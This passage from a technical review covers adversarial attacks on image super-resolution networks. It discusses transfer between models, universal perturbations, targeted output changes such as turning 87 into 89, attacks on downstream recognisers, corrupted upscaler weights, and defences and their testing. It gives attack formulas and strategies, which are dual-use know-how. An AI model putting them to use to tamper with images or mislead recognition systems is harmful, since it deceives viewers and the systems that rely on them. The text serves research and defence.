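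The calculation is also long, because each denoising step starts from the result of the previous one and the gradient has to pass back through all of them. With 50 denoising steps and 50 attack steps, one image requires 2,500 forward runs of the network and as many backward passes. Averaging over ten draws of the noise raises this to 25,000 of each. Storing the intermediate results of all 50 denoising steps may also take more memory than a graphics card has. The attacker can recompute them instead, which requires more forward runs.

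A long chain can also distort the gradient. If each of 50 steps shrinks it by 10 per cent, only about 0.5 per cent remains, and if each step enlarges it by 10 per cent, it grows by a factor of 117. The sign rule discards the gradient's overall size, but this doesn't fully remove the distortion. The low-resolution input usually guides every denoising step, so its gradient is a sum of contributions from all of them, and a few large contributions can dominate the sum and hide the others.

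An attacker can save time by passing the gradient through only the last few denoising steps of a diffusion upscaler. The gradient is then incomplete, so if the attack fails, the upscaler may still be vulnerable to a better attack. Some newer diffusion upscalers need only one or a few denoising steps. They would be good models to test first, because it is practical to compute their full gradient.

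## Whether a perturbation works on other models and other images

A perturbation computed on one upscaler usually damages the output of others too, though much less than a direct attack on each would. The damage depends mostly on which model receives the perturbation. A single perturbation can also be used on many images, and it does only slightly less damage than perturbations made for each image.

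A white-box attacker needs the model's weights, but a company that runs its own upscaler behind a website may keep them private. The attacker can instead compute the perturbation on a published model (the source model) and try it against the private one (the target model). Researchers call the damage that carries over to the target model "transfer". Transfer also matters to a picture agency that perturbs its own previews, because the agency can't know which upscaler a copier will use.

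### Eight sources and eight targets

In 2019, Choi and colleagues computed perturbations on each of their eight networks and fed the attacked images to all eight. The table gives the output PSNR in decibels on BSD100 at a budget of 8/255. Figures in brackets are for a model attacked with its own perturbation, and the averages exclude them.

| Source | ESRGAN | 4PP-EUSR | RRDB | RCAN | EDSR | EDSR-baseline | CARN | CARN-M | Average |
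|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARN | 15.24 | 21.45 | 22.15 | 23.83 | 24.12 | 26.05 | (19.40) | 33.51 | 23.8 |
| EDSR-baseline | 15.15 | 21.23 | 22.29 | 23.65 | 24.44 | (19.19) | 26.82 | 33.62 | 23.9 |
| CARN-M | 16.27 | 23.49 | 26.77 | 27.20 | 27.34 | 28.20 | 28.20 | (26.66) | 25.4 |
| EDSR | 16.26 | 23.86 | 23.57 | 25.82 | (16.14) | 32.88 | 32.80 | 37.74 | 27.6 |
| RRDB | 15.86 | 23.77 | (14.59) | 25.31 | 25.55 | 33.09 | 32.91 | 38.11 | 27.8 |
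| 4PP-EUSR | 16.16 | (15.02) | 24.71 | 26.83 | 27.25 | 32.76 | 32.87 | 37.97 | 28.4 |
| ESRGAN | (9.57) | 24.28 | 24.46 | 28.59 | 28.64 | 33.11 | 33.30 | 36.56 | 29.8 |
| RCAN | 18.94 | 26.60 | 29.74 | (15.89) | 30.57 | 35.49 | 35.57 | 40.46 | 31.1 |
| Average | 16.3 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 26.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 36.9 | |

Perturbations made on CARN and EDSR-baseline transfer best to other networks, and those made on RCAN transfer worst. When EDSR is the target, a perturbation made on EDSR itself causes a typical error of about 40 levels, while one made on CARN causes 16 and one made on RCAN causes 7.5. An attacker who has to guess the target network can therefore do about 40 per cent of the full damage with a good substitute and less than 20 per cent with a bad one. CARN and EDSR-baseline are also small networks, so they take little compute to run.

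The results vary even more by target than by source. Every perturbation from another model brings ESRGAN down to between 15 and 19 dB, while CARN-M never falls below 33 dB. By the 30 dB rule of thumb, 18 of the 56 transfers fail. In 17 of those 18, the target is EDSR-baseline, CARN or CARN-M, the three smallest networks.

The source averages are not quite comparable because each leaves out a different target. ESRGAN's omits the easiest target, and CARN-M's omits the hardest. Correcting for this brings the averages closer together but barely changes their order.

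### Shared weaknesses or general sensitivity

When a perturbation made for one super-resolution network also works on another, the reason may be that both networks amplify the same particular patterns, or that the second is so sensitive that almost any fine pattern would damage its output.

We can predict each entry in the table by adding two numbers, one for how damaging the source model's perturbations are in general and one for how easily the target model's output is degraded. These sums account for about 97 per cent of the variation among the 56 transfers, and the target's number alone accounts for about 87 per cent. Any special fit between particular pairs of models therefore explains little of the variation.

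The remaining differences mostly involve the small networks. CARN-M's perturbations do about 2.6 dB more damage to CARN and EDSR-baseline than the sum predicts, and CARN's do about 2.4 dB more to EDSR-baseline. Perturbations do not always transfer best between networks that share a design. ESRGAN is RRDB with a second round of training, but CARN and EDSR-baseline are both better substitutes for ESRGAN than RRDB is. EDSR's perturbations also do less damage to EDSR-baseline than the sum predicts.

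The order of the targets is also almost the same as under direct attack, with only 4PP-EUSR and RRDB changing places. The perturbation meant for CARN-M damages ESRGAN far more than it damages CARN-M.

These results suggest general sensitivity but don't establish it, because the table would look much the same if all eight networks amplified the same patterns to different degrees. Testing random noise of equal size would help distinguish these explanations. If the noise also brought ESRGAN down to about 16 dB, general sensitivity would explain the drop without any transfer. If ESRGAN stayed at 30 dB, the networks would have to share weaknesses to particular patterns. Choi and colleagues do not report this test. Dai and Jiang found that noise did almost no harm compared with their attack, but they added it to the reference picture, not the low-resolution input.

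A stricter control would be to mirror the perturbation before adding it to the image. Mirroring keeps the perturbation's size and much of its texture but breaks its alignment with the image.

The pictures in the supplement by Choi and colleagues give some support to the idea that the models share weaknesses. Perturbations computed on CARN and EDSR-baseline produce the same fingerprint-like textures in the other models' outputs as direct attacks do. But these examples come from one photograph, and ordinary noise might produce similar textures in a network that sharpens strongly.

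### Were some perturbations simply larger?

Perturbations made on CARN might transfer better than those made on RCAN only because they are larger. The 2019 attack left much of its perturbation budget unused, and probably used more of it on the more robust models. This would explain why the three most robust networks are also the three whose perturbations transfer best.

The input PSNRs for BSD100 appear only in a plot, so the sizes of the perturbations have to be estimated. The errors in CARN-M's output give a rough estimate, since CARN-M amplifies perturbations least. RCAN's perturbations caused a typical error of 2.4 levels in CARN-M's output, and CARN's caused 5.4. If CARN-M amplified both about equally, RCAN's perturbations were less than half the size of CARN's, which could explain most of the gap between them. But the patterns in CARN's perturbations may also affect CARN-M more, because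 the two networks are related.

Choi and colleagues prefer another explanation, that RCAN restores texture differently from other networks, so perturbations tuned to it have less effect on those networks. Scaling every perturbation to the same typical size before testing it on the target networks would distinguish the two explanations.

### Transfer among arbitrary-scale models

The 2025 study by Huang and colleagues tested transfer among five arbitrary-scale models. These are the output PSNRs on B100 at fourfold enlargement and a nominal budget of 8/255, using the complete SIAGT attack:

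| Source | LIIF | LTE | CiaoSR | A-LIIF | LMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIIF | (16.62) | 24.88 | 23.20 | 26.69 | 23.96 |
| LTE | 25.17 | (17.14) | 22.25 | 27.17 | 23.84 |
| CiaoSR | 27.01 | 27.21 | (12.35) | 27.49 | 26.08 |
| A-LIIF | 24.83 | 25.87 | 22.88 | (17.40) | 24.37 |
| LMF | 25.16 | 24.68 | 22.63 | 27.44 | (16.13) |

All 20 transfers fall below 30 dB, and their average is 25.1 dB. A perturbation made for LIIF causes a typical error of 14.5 levels in LTE's output, which is again about 40 per cent of the error from attacking LTE directly (35 levels). The upscaling factor matters little, as LTE's score stays between 24.9 and 26.7 dB from twofold to thirtyfold enlargement.

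Perturbations made on CiaoSR were nearly twice as large as those made on LIIF and LTE, but they transferred worst to every target model. LIIF, for example, amplified perturbations from CiaoSR by a factor of about 2 and those from LTE by about 4.6. Size alone therefore does not determine how well a perturbation transfers. Attacks on CiaoSR seem to find patterns that mainly affect CiaoSR, much as Choi and colleagues suggested for RCAN.

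The results may be uniform partly because some of the models have similar encoders. Most of the damage to LIIF seems to arise in its encoder, so two models with the same encoder design could easily share weaknesses. Huang and colleagues stress the differences between the five models, but these lie mainly in how each model turns features into colours. The study does not name the encoders, but models of this type commonly use one of a few standard ones, such as EDSR-baseline, so some of the five may share an encoder design. Repeating the test on versions of LIIF that differ only in their encoder would show how much this matters.

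### A loss that enlarges differences between neighbouring points

Huang and colleagues added SIAGT's extra loss term specifically to improve transfer. While the main loss compares the attacked image with the clean one, the extra loss compares each sampled point of the attacked image with another point very close to it:

L_TR = ‖Ψ(X, Λ + ΔG) − Ψ(X, Λ)‖₂

Here Ψ gives the model's colours for the attacked input X, Λ is the set of sampled coordinates, and ΔG is a set of random shifts of up to 0.005 in each direction. LIIF's coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, so on a typical B100 input the largest shift is about a quarter of an input pixel. The attack maximises the main loss plus twice the extra one.

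Suppose two neighbouring points on a plain wall both have brightness 120. The main loss is the same whether both rise to 150 or one rises to 150 and the other falls to 90. The extra loss is zero in the first case and large in the second, so it favours a broken-up texture over a smooth shift.

The extra loss is meant to add fine detail that should harm any upscaler, but its measured benefit to transfer is small. When a perturbation made on LIIF is applied to LTE, the extra loss lowers the output PSNR from 25.42 to 24.88 dB, an increase of about 6 per cent in the typical error. At fourfold enlargement, it lowers PSNR in all 20 source-target pairs, but by only 0.33 dB on average and 0.60 dB at most. When LMF is the source, two of the four reductions are below 0.05 dB.

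The extra loss improved transfer in every pair, which is unlikely to be luck, and it seems to work roughly as intended. When LTE enlarged B100 images attacked through LIIF, the average difference between neighbouring output pixels was 7 per cent higher with the extra loss than without it. Choosing a good source model helps an attacker far more. When the target is LIIF, using LTE as the source instead of CiaoSR lowers the output PSNR by 1.84 dB. Raising the extra loss's weight above 2 hardly improved transfer further and weakened the attack on the source model.

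### Methods borrowed from image classification

Attacks on classifiers have had the transfer problem for much longer, and researchers have developed many remedies. Huang and colleagues tried two. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation doesn't depend too closely on one exact view. ILA starts from an existing perturbation and strengthens the change it makes in one of the network's internal layers. The table shows the output PSNR of LIIF at fourfold enlargement on B100:

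| Source | DIM (dB) | ILA (dB) | SIAGT (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIIF itself | 33.14 | 19.34 | 16.62 |
| LTE | 34.27 | 31.54 | 25.17 |
| CiaoSR | 30.76 | 29.67 | 27.01 |

DIM fails even when the attacker has full access to the model. A likely reason is that an upscaler responds to the exact arrangement of neighbouring pixels. Resizing disturbs that arrangement, so gradients from different sizes may largely cancel. A classifier's gradients still agree across resized copies because resizing doesn't change what the image shows.

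ILA's perturbations work well against LIIF when they are made on LIIF, but lose most of their effect when they are made on LTE. SIAGT's perturbations from LTE, made without the extra loss or any other aid to transfer, bring LIIF down to 25.36 dB, so both borrowed methods did worse than using no transfer method. This may not hold for every such method, and these two might improve with settings chosen for upscalers.

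DIM's failure hints at what the missing noise control would have shown, because its perturbations are badly aimed but obey the same nominal limits as SIAGT's. Perturbations made on LTE cause a typical error of about 5 levels in LIIF's output with DIM and 14 with SIAGT. If the two attacks changed the input by similar amounts, which the study does not report, most of the damage that SIAGT transfers comes from the pattern of its perturbations and could not be caused by random noise.

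Neither study computes one perturbation on several source models at once, a standard approach in classification. Averaging the damage over CARN, EDSR-baseline and RRDB, for instance, should favour patterns that all three amplify.

### One perturbation for many images

Choi and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for each of their networks by averaging the damage over K images:

F(Δ) = (1/K) · Σ ‖f(clip₀,₁(Xₖ + Δ)) − f(Xₖ)‖₂

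Xₖ is the k-th clean image and Δ is the pattern added to all of them. The attack updates Δ in 50 small steps, as it does for a single image. For the 100 images of BSD100, this takes 5,000 gradient computations, the same as attacking each image separately. But the attacker can then add the pattern to new images without computing more gradients.

Δ has a fixed width and height, so all the images must be the same size. Choi and colleagues therefore cropped each one to its centre. They didn't test whether Δ would still work if an attacker tiled it across a larger image.

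The universal attack was slightly weaker than the attack on individual images, although it changed the inputs slightly more. An average over 100 images varies less from step to step, so pixels probably reverse direction less often and end up closer to the edge of the budget, which would explain the larger change. ESRGAN and 4PP-EUSR were the most vulnerable of the learned models, and bicubic interpolation was again the most robust. Yue and colleagues later tested their defence only against the attack on individual images because that attack succeeds more often.

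In a completely linear upscaler, the amplification of a pattern would not depend on the image, so the best perturbation would be the same for every image, apart from pixels too close to black or white to change freely. Real upscalers amplify a pattern by different amounts depending on the surrounding pixels, which is why an attack on a single image does better. The universal attack, which uses one pattern for a hundred different photographs, is only slightly weaker, which suggests that much of the amplification does not depend on the image.

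Choi and colleagues measured this damage on the same images they used to compute the pattern, so the figures may overstate the attack's effect. In their one check on new images, they took the pattern computed for RCAN on BSD100, with a budget of 4/255, and added it to images from Set14. RCAN's enlargements again showed artefacts, but the supplement shows this only in pictures, without PSNRs, and only for that network. Computing the pattern on half of BSD100 and testing it on the other half would give stronger evidence.

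A universal perturbation still depends on the model. Choi and colleagues compute it from one trained network's gradients and do not report trying it on another, although Mohus and Li's review describes it as independent of the model's training. A pattern that worked on new images and new models would be most useful to an attacker, who could simply download it.

### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can send images to a private upscaler and see the results could attack it without a source model. One method is to send two copies of an image, one with a single pixel value slightly brightened and the other with the same value slightly darkened, and see which copy degrades the output more. The sign-gradient attack needs only this direction for each value. A colour image of 80 by 120 pixels has 28,800 values, so one step would take 57,600 queries and 50 steps almost 2.9 million. Testing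 random changes to many pixels at once needs fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate. A service that rounds or compresses its outputs would also hide the effect of very small changes.

Copying the upscaler may be more practical. Each query gives the attacker a small image and its enlargement, the kind of pair that developers use to train upscalers. The attacker could train a substitute on these pairs and compute gradients from it. The resulting perturbations may or may not transfer well to the target. ESRGAN and RRDB show that sharing an architecture is not enough, but a copy trained to imitate the target's outputs might also learn where the target's gain is high.

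Neither approach seems to have been tried on upscalers in published work. All three attack papers that Mohus and Li found in 2023 assume a white-box attacker. In 2026, Dai and Jiang still listed query-based attacks as future work. They also say, without giving figures, that transfer between models that use a reference picture remains difficult because the models match and combine features differently.

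There is almost as little evidence on transfer between different types of upscaler. CiaoSR uses attention, and perturbations from the other four models bring it down to 22–23 dB, so attention evidently does not block transfer. But this result covers only attention within an arbitrary-scale model, and CiaoSR may share an encoder with the others. A fairer test would use the published weights of EDSR, SwinIR and a diffusion upscaler as both sources and targets, with equal-sized perturbations and a random-noise control.

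## Changing what the upscaled image shows and what other systems read in it

An attack can change what the enlarged image shows. Choi and colleagues made one upscaler turn the number 87 into 89 and another make open eyes look half closed, but two examples are far from enough to show that an attacker can impose any content. Programs that read the enlarged image also make many more mistakes under attack, though the published tests do not establish how much of the increase comes from the upscaler.

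### Steering the output towards a chosen image

The ordinary attack pushes the output away from the clean one, while a targeted attack pulls it towards an image that the attacker has picked. In 2019, Choi and colleagues needed only a small change to their update rule to do this:

X̃ₙ₊₁ = clip₀,₁( Xₙ − (ε/T) · sign(∇‖f(Xₙ) − f(X*)‖₂) )

X* is the target, and the minus sign makes each step reduce the distance. The attack can start from the clean image without a random perturbation because the clean output already differs from the target, so the gradient is not zero.

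The first demonstration used two adjacent frames of a video called "foreman", one with the man's eyes open and one with them half closed. The attack perturbed the open-eyed frame so that 4PP-EUSR's enlargement of it resembled the half-closed one. Ten of 20 observers saw closed eyes in the result. The second demonstration used a photograph of a score card showing the number 87. All 20 observers read the number as 89 in ESRGAN's enlargement of the attacked photograph.

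Both demonstrations used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. This allows an input PSNR as low as 24 dB, so the attacked inputs may not pass the 30 dB test for looking identical. Choi and colleagues judge that the attacked video frame still looked more like the original small frame than like the small target.

A successful targeted attack is more worrying than an ordinary one because the output may look normal. Viewers who see fingerprint-like stripes all over a picture know not to trust it, but they have no such reason to doubt a clean-looking 89.

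### Why two examples are not enough

In both examples the target was very close to the original. Adjacent video frames are nearly identical, and 87 and 89 differ in one digit, where a 7 needs little more than an extra stroke to look like a 9. Suppose that stroke is 100 levels darker than the background in the small target image. The budget lets the attacker draw it only 16 levels darker, so the upscaler has to amplify the difference about six times. ESRGAN can probably do this, since its typical output error under the ordinary attack was more than ten times the budget.

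An upscaler should hardly amplify broad changes in brightness, so a change of 16 levels across a large area would stay at roughly 16, far too little to turn a dark coat white. The theorem of Gottschling and colleagues is similarly restricted to large images whose small versions are nearly alike.

The 2019 study also lacks a simple control, which would be to move each pixel of the small original towards the small target by up to 16 levels, without computing gradients, and enlarge the result. If the eyes already looked half closed, the upscaler would only have enlarged a change the attacker had made in the small image, and the demonstration would be little evidence of weaknesses in the upscaler.

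The observer test for the eyes is hard to interpret. The target's eyes were only half closed, so some people might have called them open even in the target image, and the study does not report how many observers saw closed eyes in the clean enlargement. The result for the number is much clearer, but it comes from twenty people looking at one picture, so it only measures how convincing that picture is. A proper test would try to turn each of the ten digits into each of the others, on many photographs and several upscalers, and have people who don't know the target read the results. It could then try targets that differ more and more from the original.

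### Attacks aimed at the next program

Upscaled images often go to another program instead of a human viewer. In 2018, *When deep fool meets deep prior* presented three attacks on such programs: one on a classifier, one on a program that captions images, and one on a style-transfer program, which redraws one picture in the style of another.

The paper treats the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem. In general, the attacker can treat the upscaler and the program that reads its output as one long network. If that program is a classifier and g is the gradient of its error with respect to the enlarged image, the gradient with respect to the small image is Jᵀg, where J is the upscaler's Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives. A pattern gets a large gradient only if the upscaler amplifies it and the classifier is sensitive to the result. The attack may therefore succeed with much less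 visible damage to the enlarged image than the ordinary attack needs.

Yin and colleagues also say that their attacks hardly affect the use of the small images. A system that reads the small image directly would then behave almost normally, and the mistake would appear only after upscaling. Someone who checked only the small image could therefore miss it.

In *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free*, Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022) describe a joint attack on an upscaler and a captioning system, but consider it impractical because the attacker has to know both. An attacker could more simply target only the upscaler, hoping to disrupt the program that uses its output, or only a classifier, hoping that the perturbation still works after upscaling.

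### Recognition after an ordinary attack

In 2025, Huang and colleagues tested the option of attacking only the upscaler. They used SIAGT against LIIF and then ran three existing recognition programs on the enlarged images. The text came from TextZoom, a collection of 4,373 small photographs of real-world text, and the program that read it was MORAN. RetinaFace looked for faces in WIDER FACE photographs that Huang and colleagues had shrunk fourfold. A text reader from Baidu read house numbers from the SVHN collection. These are the accuracies in per cent:

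| Test | Clean small image | Clean image, upscaled | Attacked image, upscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 58.6 | 60.0 | 28.1 |
| Text, medium | 36.6 | 37.6 | 24.7 |
| Text, hard | 29.3 | 29.3 | 26.2 |
| Text, average | 42.5 | 43.4 | 26.4 |
| Faces, easy | 81.59 | 91.83 | 29.41 |
| Faces, medium | 61.13 | 85.66 | 20.86 |
| Faces, hard | 26.09 | 53.53 | 9.71 |
| Faces, average | 56.27 | 77.00 | 19.99 |
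| House numbers | 54.25 | 55.15 | 25.02 |

Face detection declined the most. Huang and colleagues report a fall of 36.28 percentage points relative to the clean small images. Relative to the clean upscaled images, which they use as the baseline for text, the fall is 57 points. The test measures only whether the program finds a face, not whether it recognises the person.

Accuracy on easy text fell by more than half, while accuracy on hard text fell by only about a tenth. For faces, by contrast, the proportional loss was largest in the hard set. The few hard text images that MORAN could read may have had unusually bold lettering, but the study does not examine this.

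Huang and colleagues omitted the most important control, which is to run the recognition programs on the attacked small images without upscaling. The perturbation might mislead a text reader directly, in which case some of the loss would have occurred without an upscaler. This is unlikely to explain most of the loss, because the perturbation was faint and SIAGT computed it without using any of the recognition programs, yet it heavily damages LIIF's output. But the upscaler's share of the loss remains unmeasured. Enlarging the attacked images with bicubic interpolation would also help, since the recognition programs would then receive images of the same size as LIIF's.

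The missing control matters to anyone deciding whether to use an upscaler. On clean images, LIIF improved the reading of text and house numbers by only 0.9 points each. If attacked small images are still readable, an operator who fears an attack should leave the upscaler out of these two systems. The choice is harder for face detection, which gains almost 21 points from upscaling.

### Perturbations made without the upscaler

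Rajabi and colleagues tested attacks that target only a classifier. In one experiment, they trained a small ten-class classifier on low-resolution images and used it to compute one-step FGSM perturbations. They then enlarged the attacked images fourfold with an upscaler called CAR, which they had not used to compute the attack, and classified the results with ResNet101, a much larger network. They included only images that ResNet101 classified correctly after clean upscaling.

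An enlarged image can look nearly undamaged and still mislead a classifier. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels, ResNet101 misclassified 88.8 per cent of the attacked images. The typical pixel error grew from 2.5 levels in the input to 7.8 in the output, an amplification factor of about 3, compared with about 16 when Choi and colleagues attacked EDSR directly.

The misclassification rate is surprisingly high, however, and depends little on the budget. Doubling the budget to 0.02 raised the rate only to 92.8 per cent. Rajabi and colleagues also perturbed large images instead, shrank them and enlarged them again with CAR. These perturbations misled a similar classifier in only 29.2 per cent of cases at a budget of 0.01, and in 75.5 per cent at 0.05. Shrinking weakens a fine perturbation, which may account for the gap. As a control, random noise of equal size should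 have gone through the same steps, but Rajabi and colleagues leave random noise as an open question.

They also measured how much of an attack survives shrinking and enlarging. A classifier trained to resist attacks made errors on 71.5 per cent of the perturbed large images. After CAR shrank and enlarged the images, the rate was 71.6 per cent at twofold enlargement and 63.6 per cent at fourfold. An upscaler that restores an image faithfully will also restore much of the perturbation, so these results can be explained without any special weakness in the upscaler.

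### Upscalers with altered weights

An attacker can also corrupt the upscaler itself, for example through a compromised download, and leave the input unchanged. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (February 2026) describes AdvSR, which trains an upscaler to restore images well while making a classifier label war planes as tractor trailers. With a five-class classifier, 68 to 82 per cent of war planes were mislabelled this way, depending on the upscaler, compared with 4 per cent for clean upscalers. Accuracy on the other classes stayed at 97 per cent or higher. With 20 classes, the rate fell to between 14 and 26 per cent and the images became visibly worse. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, September 2026) describes a detector trained on the strength of different frequencies in the enlarged images.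 It distinguished clean from corrupted outputs with 96 to 97 per cent accuracy for EDSR and SwinIR and 84.5 per cent for SRCNN. When trained without SRCNN data, it classified every corrupted SRCNN output as clean.

### Perturbing images to protect them

Huang and colleagues propose that picture agencies perturb their previews to stop unauthorised upscaling. The same method could also protect the low-resolution previews that streaming services show to non-subscribers.

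This protection depends on the perturbation transferring to the model the copier uses. Huang and colleagues tested transfer only among arbitrary-scale models, but a copier could use a fixed-scale model such as ESRGAN. The perturbation must also survive compression by websites and video services, which Huang and colleagues did not test. It must also survive anything the copier does to the preview before upscaling it, including the simple defences that researchers have tried.

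The owner publishes the preview once, but the copier can try many upscalers, keep the best result, and try again when better models appear. The copier can also use bicubic interpolation, which amplifies the perturbation very little. At best, then, the protection denies the copier the extra detail that a learned upscaler would add.

Perturbing each frame of a video separately would be slow. A two-minute preview at 24 frames per second has 2,880 frames. At SIAGT's speed on LIIF, perturbing them all would take about 3.7 hours if they were as small as the B100 inputs. At 480 by 270 pixels, it would take about two days if the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Applying one universal perturbation to every frame would be much faster, but a copier who collected enough frames might be able to estimate the fixed pattern and subtract it.

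Rajabi and colleagues instead want to stop a face-recognition system from identifying people in small photographs that it upscales first. They perturbed large photographs of celebrities with a pattern computed on three classifiers, then shrank the photographs and enlarged them with four upscalers at factors of 2 or 4. A commercial recognition service identified between 33 and 87 per cent of the unperturbed faces after upscaling, but fewer than 2 per cent of the perturbed ones. It still detected a face in nearly every picture.

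This protection has an easier task because it only has to mislead the recognition system and can leave the picture intact. However, the kind of perturbation used in this test is often visible, and Rajabi and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to work against future systems. They consider the method better suited to making mass recognition less effective than to protecting any one person. A perturbation that defeats today's upscalers may likewise fail against later ones, because the published preview stays the same while upscalers improve.

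## Defences and how well they have been tested

Most published defences cut the error from existing attacks by more than half, and some only slightly reduce accuracy on clean images. But the tests behind these figures are weak. Some used perturbations computed without the defence, and others used attacks that were short or took very small steps.

### Resizing the input

The simplest defences change the small image just before upscaling. In 2019, Choi and colleagues shrank images attacked at a budget of 8/255 by one pixel, then resized them to their original dimensions and gave them to EDSR. The output PSNR rose from 16.14 to 25.01 dB, so the typical error fell from 40 levels to 14.

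Resizing weakens a perturbation by mixing neighbouring pixels. When a row of 100 pixels shrinks to 99, each new pixel is slightly wider than an old one, so the new pixels almost line up with old ones near the edges but fall halfway between them in the middle. There, each new pixel is roughly the average of two old ones, so an alternating perturbation of +8, −8, +8 disappears. A quarter of the way along, linear interpolation gives ¾ × 8 − ¼ × 8 = 4, half the original strength. Resizing the row back to 100 pixels weakens the pattern again.

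The same mixing removes fine detail from the photograph. The 2019 study does not report this loss, but in 2020 Choi and colleagues measured it for random resizing, a related defence, on the smaller version of EDSR. Accuracy on clean images fell from 27.54 to 26.32 dB, which means about 15 per cent more error. Some of the 14 levels of error left in the 2019 test may therefore come from lost detail rather than from the attack.

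### Averaging over flips and rotations

The other defence in the 2019 study is geometric self-ensemble. EDSR upscales eight flipped and rotated versions of the image, then the method reverses the flips and rotations and averages the outputs. This raised the PSNR to 23.47 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of 17 levels. A perturbation computed for one orientation is less effective in the other seven, and averaging partly cancels errors that differ between the outputs.

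The errors in the eight outputs must have had a good deal in common, though. If they had been unrelated and each as large as under the direct attack (40 levels), averaging would have divided the error by √8 and left 14 levels, but the measured error was higher. Developers usually train upscalers on flipped and rotated photographs, which teaches the network to treat all orientations alike. If a network did this perfectly, self-ensemble would give it no protection.

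### Attackers who know about the defence

Choi and colleagues applied both defences to images they had already attacked and reported no attack designed to defeat them, so their results resemble those of a transfer test. An undefended EDSR reaches 24.12 dB when the perturbation was computed for a different network, CARN, which is about the same as it reaches with either defence.

An attacker who knows that the user resizes the image can treat resizing and upscaling as a single function. If the matrix R stands for resizing and f for the network, the output for the attacker's image X is f(RX), and the gradient with respect to X is Rᵀ times the gradient at RX. The attack can then search for patterns that survive resizing. Against self-ensemble, the attacker can differentiate the average of the eight outputs, which takes about eight times as long.

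Random resizing complicates the attack because a gradient computed for one size may be wrong for the next, but the attacker can average the gradient over many random sizes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method in 2018 to defeat random resizing in image classification. Citing their paper, Yue and colleagues note that early defences based on image transformations apply only when the attacker does not know about the defence.

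A convincing test of a defence must attack the complete system. The tester should average over random components and find a way around any component that blocks gradients. The attack should use several step sizes and random starts, and run until further steps add no damage. Perturbations made on an undefended copy of the model provide a useful check. If they do more damage than the direct attack, the direct attack has failed to find the worst case.

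A test of an upscaler should compare its output with the true photograph, both with and without an attack, as well as comparing the attacked output with the clean output. If a test made only the second comparison, a network that returned the same grey picture for every input would have an infinite PSNR.

### Entropy regularisation

In 2020, Choi and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first defence for upscalers themselves. Entropy regularisation changes how the network learns, so that its internal features vary less. It works as follows:

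1. Take the features from the last layer before the network enlarges the image.
2. For each channel, train a small additional network to estimate c(x), the share of feature values below x.
3. Estimate the probability of each feature value as p(x) = c(x + δ/2) − c(x − δ/2), where δ is the width of a window around x.
4. Average −log₂ p(x) over all the features to get the entropy loss, Lₑ.
5. Train the upscaler on L = Lᵣ + λLₑ, where Lᵣ is its usual loss and λ sets the weight of the new one.
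6. During training only, add random noise between −δ/2 and δ/2 to every feature.

A feature contributes 1 bit to the average if half of its channel's values fall within the window around it, and 4 bits if only a sixteenth do. Training therefore pushes the values in each channel closer together, and the features change less when someone perturbs the input.

The noise alone did not help, because the network learned to spread its feature values so far apart that the noise no longer mattered. The entropy loss helped on its own, and combining the two worked best, probably because each keeps the network from getting around the other. With only the entropy loss, the network could lower the loss without making the output steadier, by shrinking all its features and scaling them back up in the next layer. Noise makes this harder because it would drown out very small features.

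The best-known result is against the feature disruptive attack, which targets internal features instead of the output. At a budget of 4/255, the defence raised the smaller EDSR from 31.65 to 41.03 dB, cutting the typical error from 6.7 levels to 2.3. Choi and colleagues tested six upscalers with this attack and with I-FGSM, at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. The defence helped in every case except CARN under I-FGSM at 4/255. Choi and colleagues do not explain this exception, but CARN was generally the most robust of the six without a defence, so it may have had less unnecessary gain to remove.

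This test is fairer than the resizing test because the density estimator and the noise are used only during training, so an ordinary white-box attack on the finished network tests the whole defence. However, the gain of 9.4 dB comes from the weaker attack, whose objective depends on the kind of features that the defence reshapes. I-FGSM is stronger, but Choi and colleagues ran it with small equal steps, which may have missed the worst perturbation.

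At λ = 1, the weight used for EDSR in these tests, the defence lowered PSNR on clean images by 0.26 dB. Narrowing the window width δ from 10 to 0.01 also made the network more robust, but lowered its clean PSNR from 27.34 to 26.89 dB.

### Combining it with adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it to produce the correct output anyway. Choi and colleagues trained the smaller EDSR on both clean images and images attacked with a single step of 8/255. Adversarial training worked about as well as entropy regularisation against the feature disruptive attack, but less well against I-FGSM. Combining the two defences worked best against both attacks.

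The comparison may be unfair to adversarial training. If the attack measures distance from the clean output, a single step from the clean image has no usable direction. Choi and colleagues mention neither a random start nor a different loss for this experiment. If they used neither, the network may have trained on perturbations closer to random noise than to real attacks.

### Removing high frequencies at random

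Yue and colleagues combined adversarial training with a filter inside the network. The filter uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to very fine stripes. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. The position (u, v) of a coefficient gives its vertical and horizontal frequency, and its normalised frequency is

r = √(u² + v²) / r_max,

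where r_max is the largest value of √(u² + v²), so r runs from 0 to 1.

The filter draws a random threshold between 0.43 and 0.5 and keeps every coefficient below it. It randomly sets some of those above it to zero, then converts the result back. Yue and colleagues added these filters to CDC, an upscaler designed for real camera images, placing one at the start and two in each of its six main blocks.

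The filters also remove real detail, so a small classifier first examines the image's cosine transform and turns them off if the image looks clean. Yue and colleagues trained the classifier on clean images and on attacks against an undefended network. They then froze it and trained the upscaler with two-step attacks at 6/255.

They tested several versions with a 10-step attack. These are the PSNRs in decibels against the true photographs:

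| Version of CDC | No attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.33 | 23.05 | 18.98 |
| Fixed filter | 28.27 | 24.28 | 21.80 |
| Random filter | 28.56 | 25.81 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial training | 29.27 | 23.78 | 22.13 |
| Random filter and adversarial training | 28.45 | 27.67 | 26.73 |
| Complete defence, with classifier | 29.30 | 27.65 | 26.88 |

At an attack budget of 8/255, the complete defence cut the typical error from 29 levels to 12, compared with about 9 without an attack. At 1/255, it gained only 0.24 dB over the undefended network. The classifier helps mainly on clean images, where it recovers almost all the accuracy lost to the filters.

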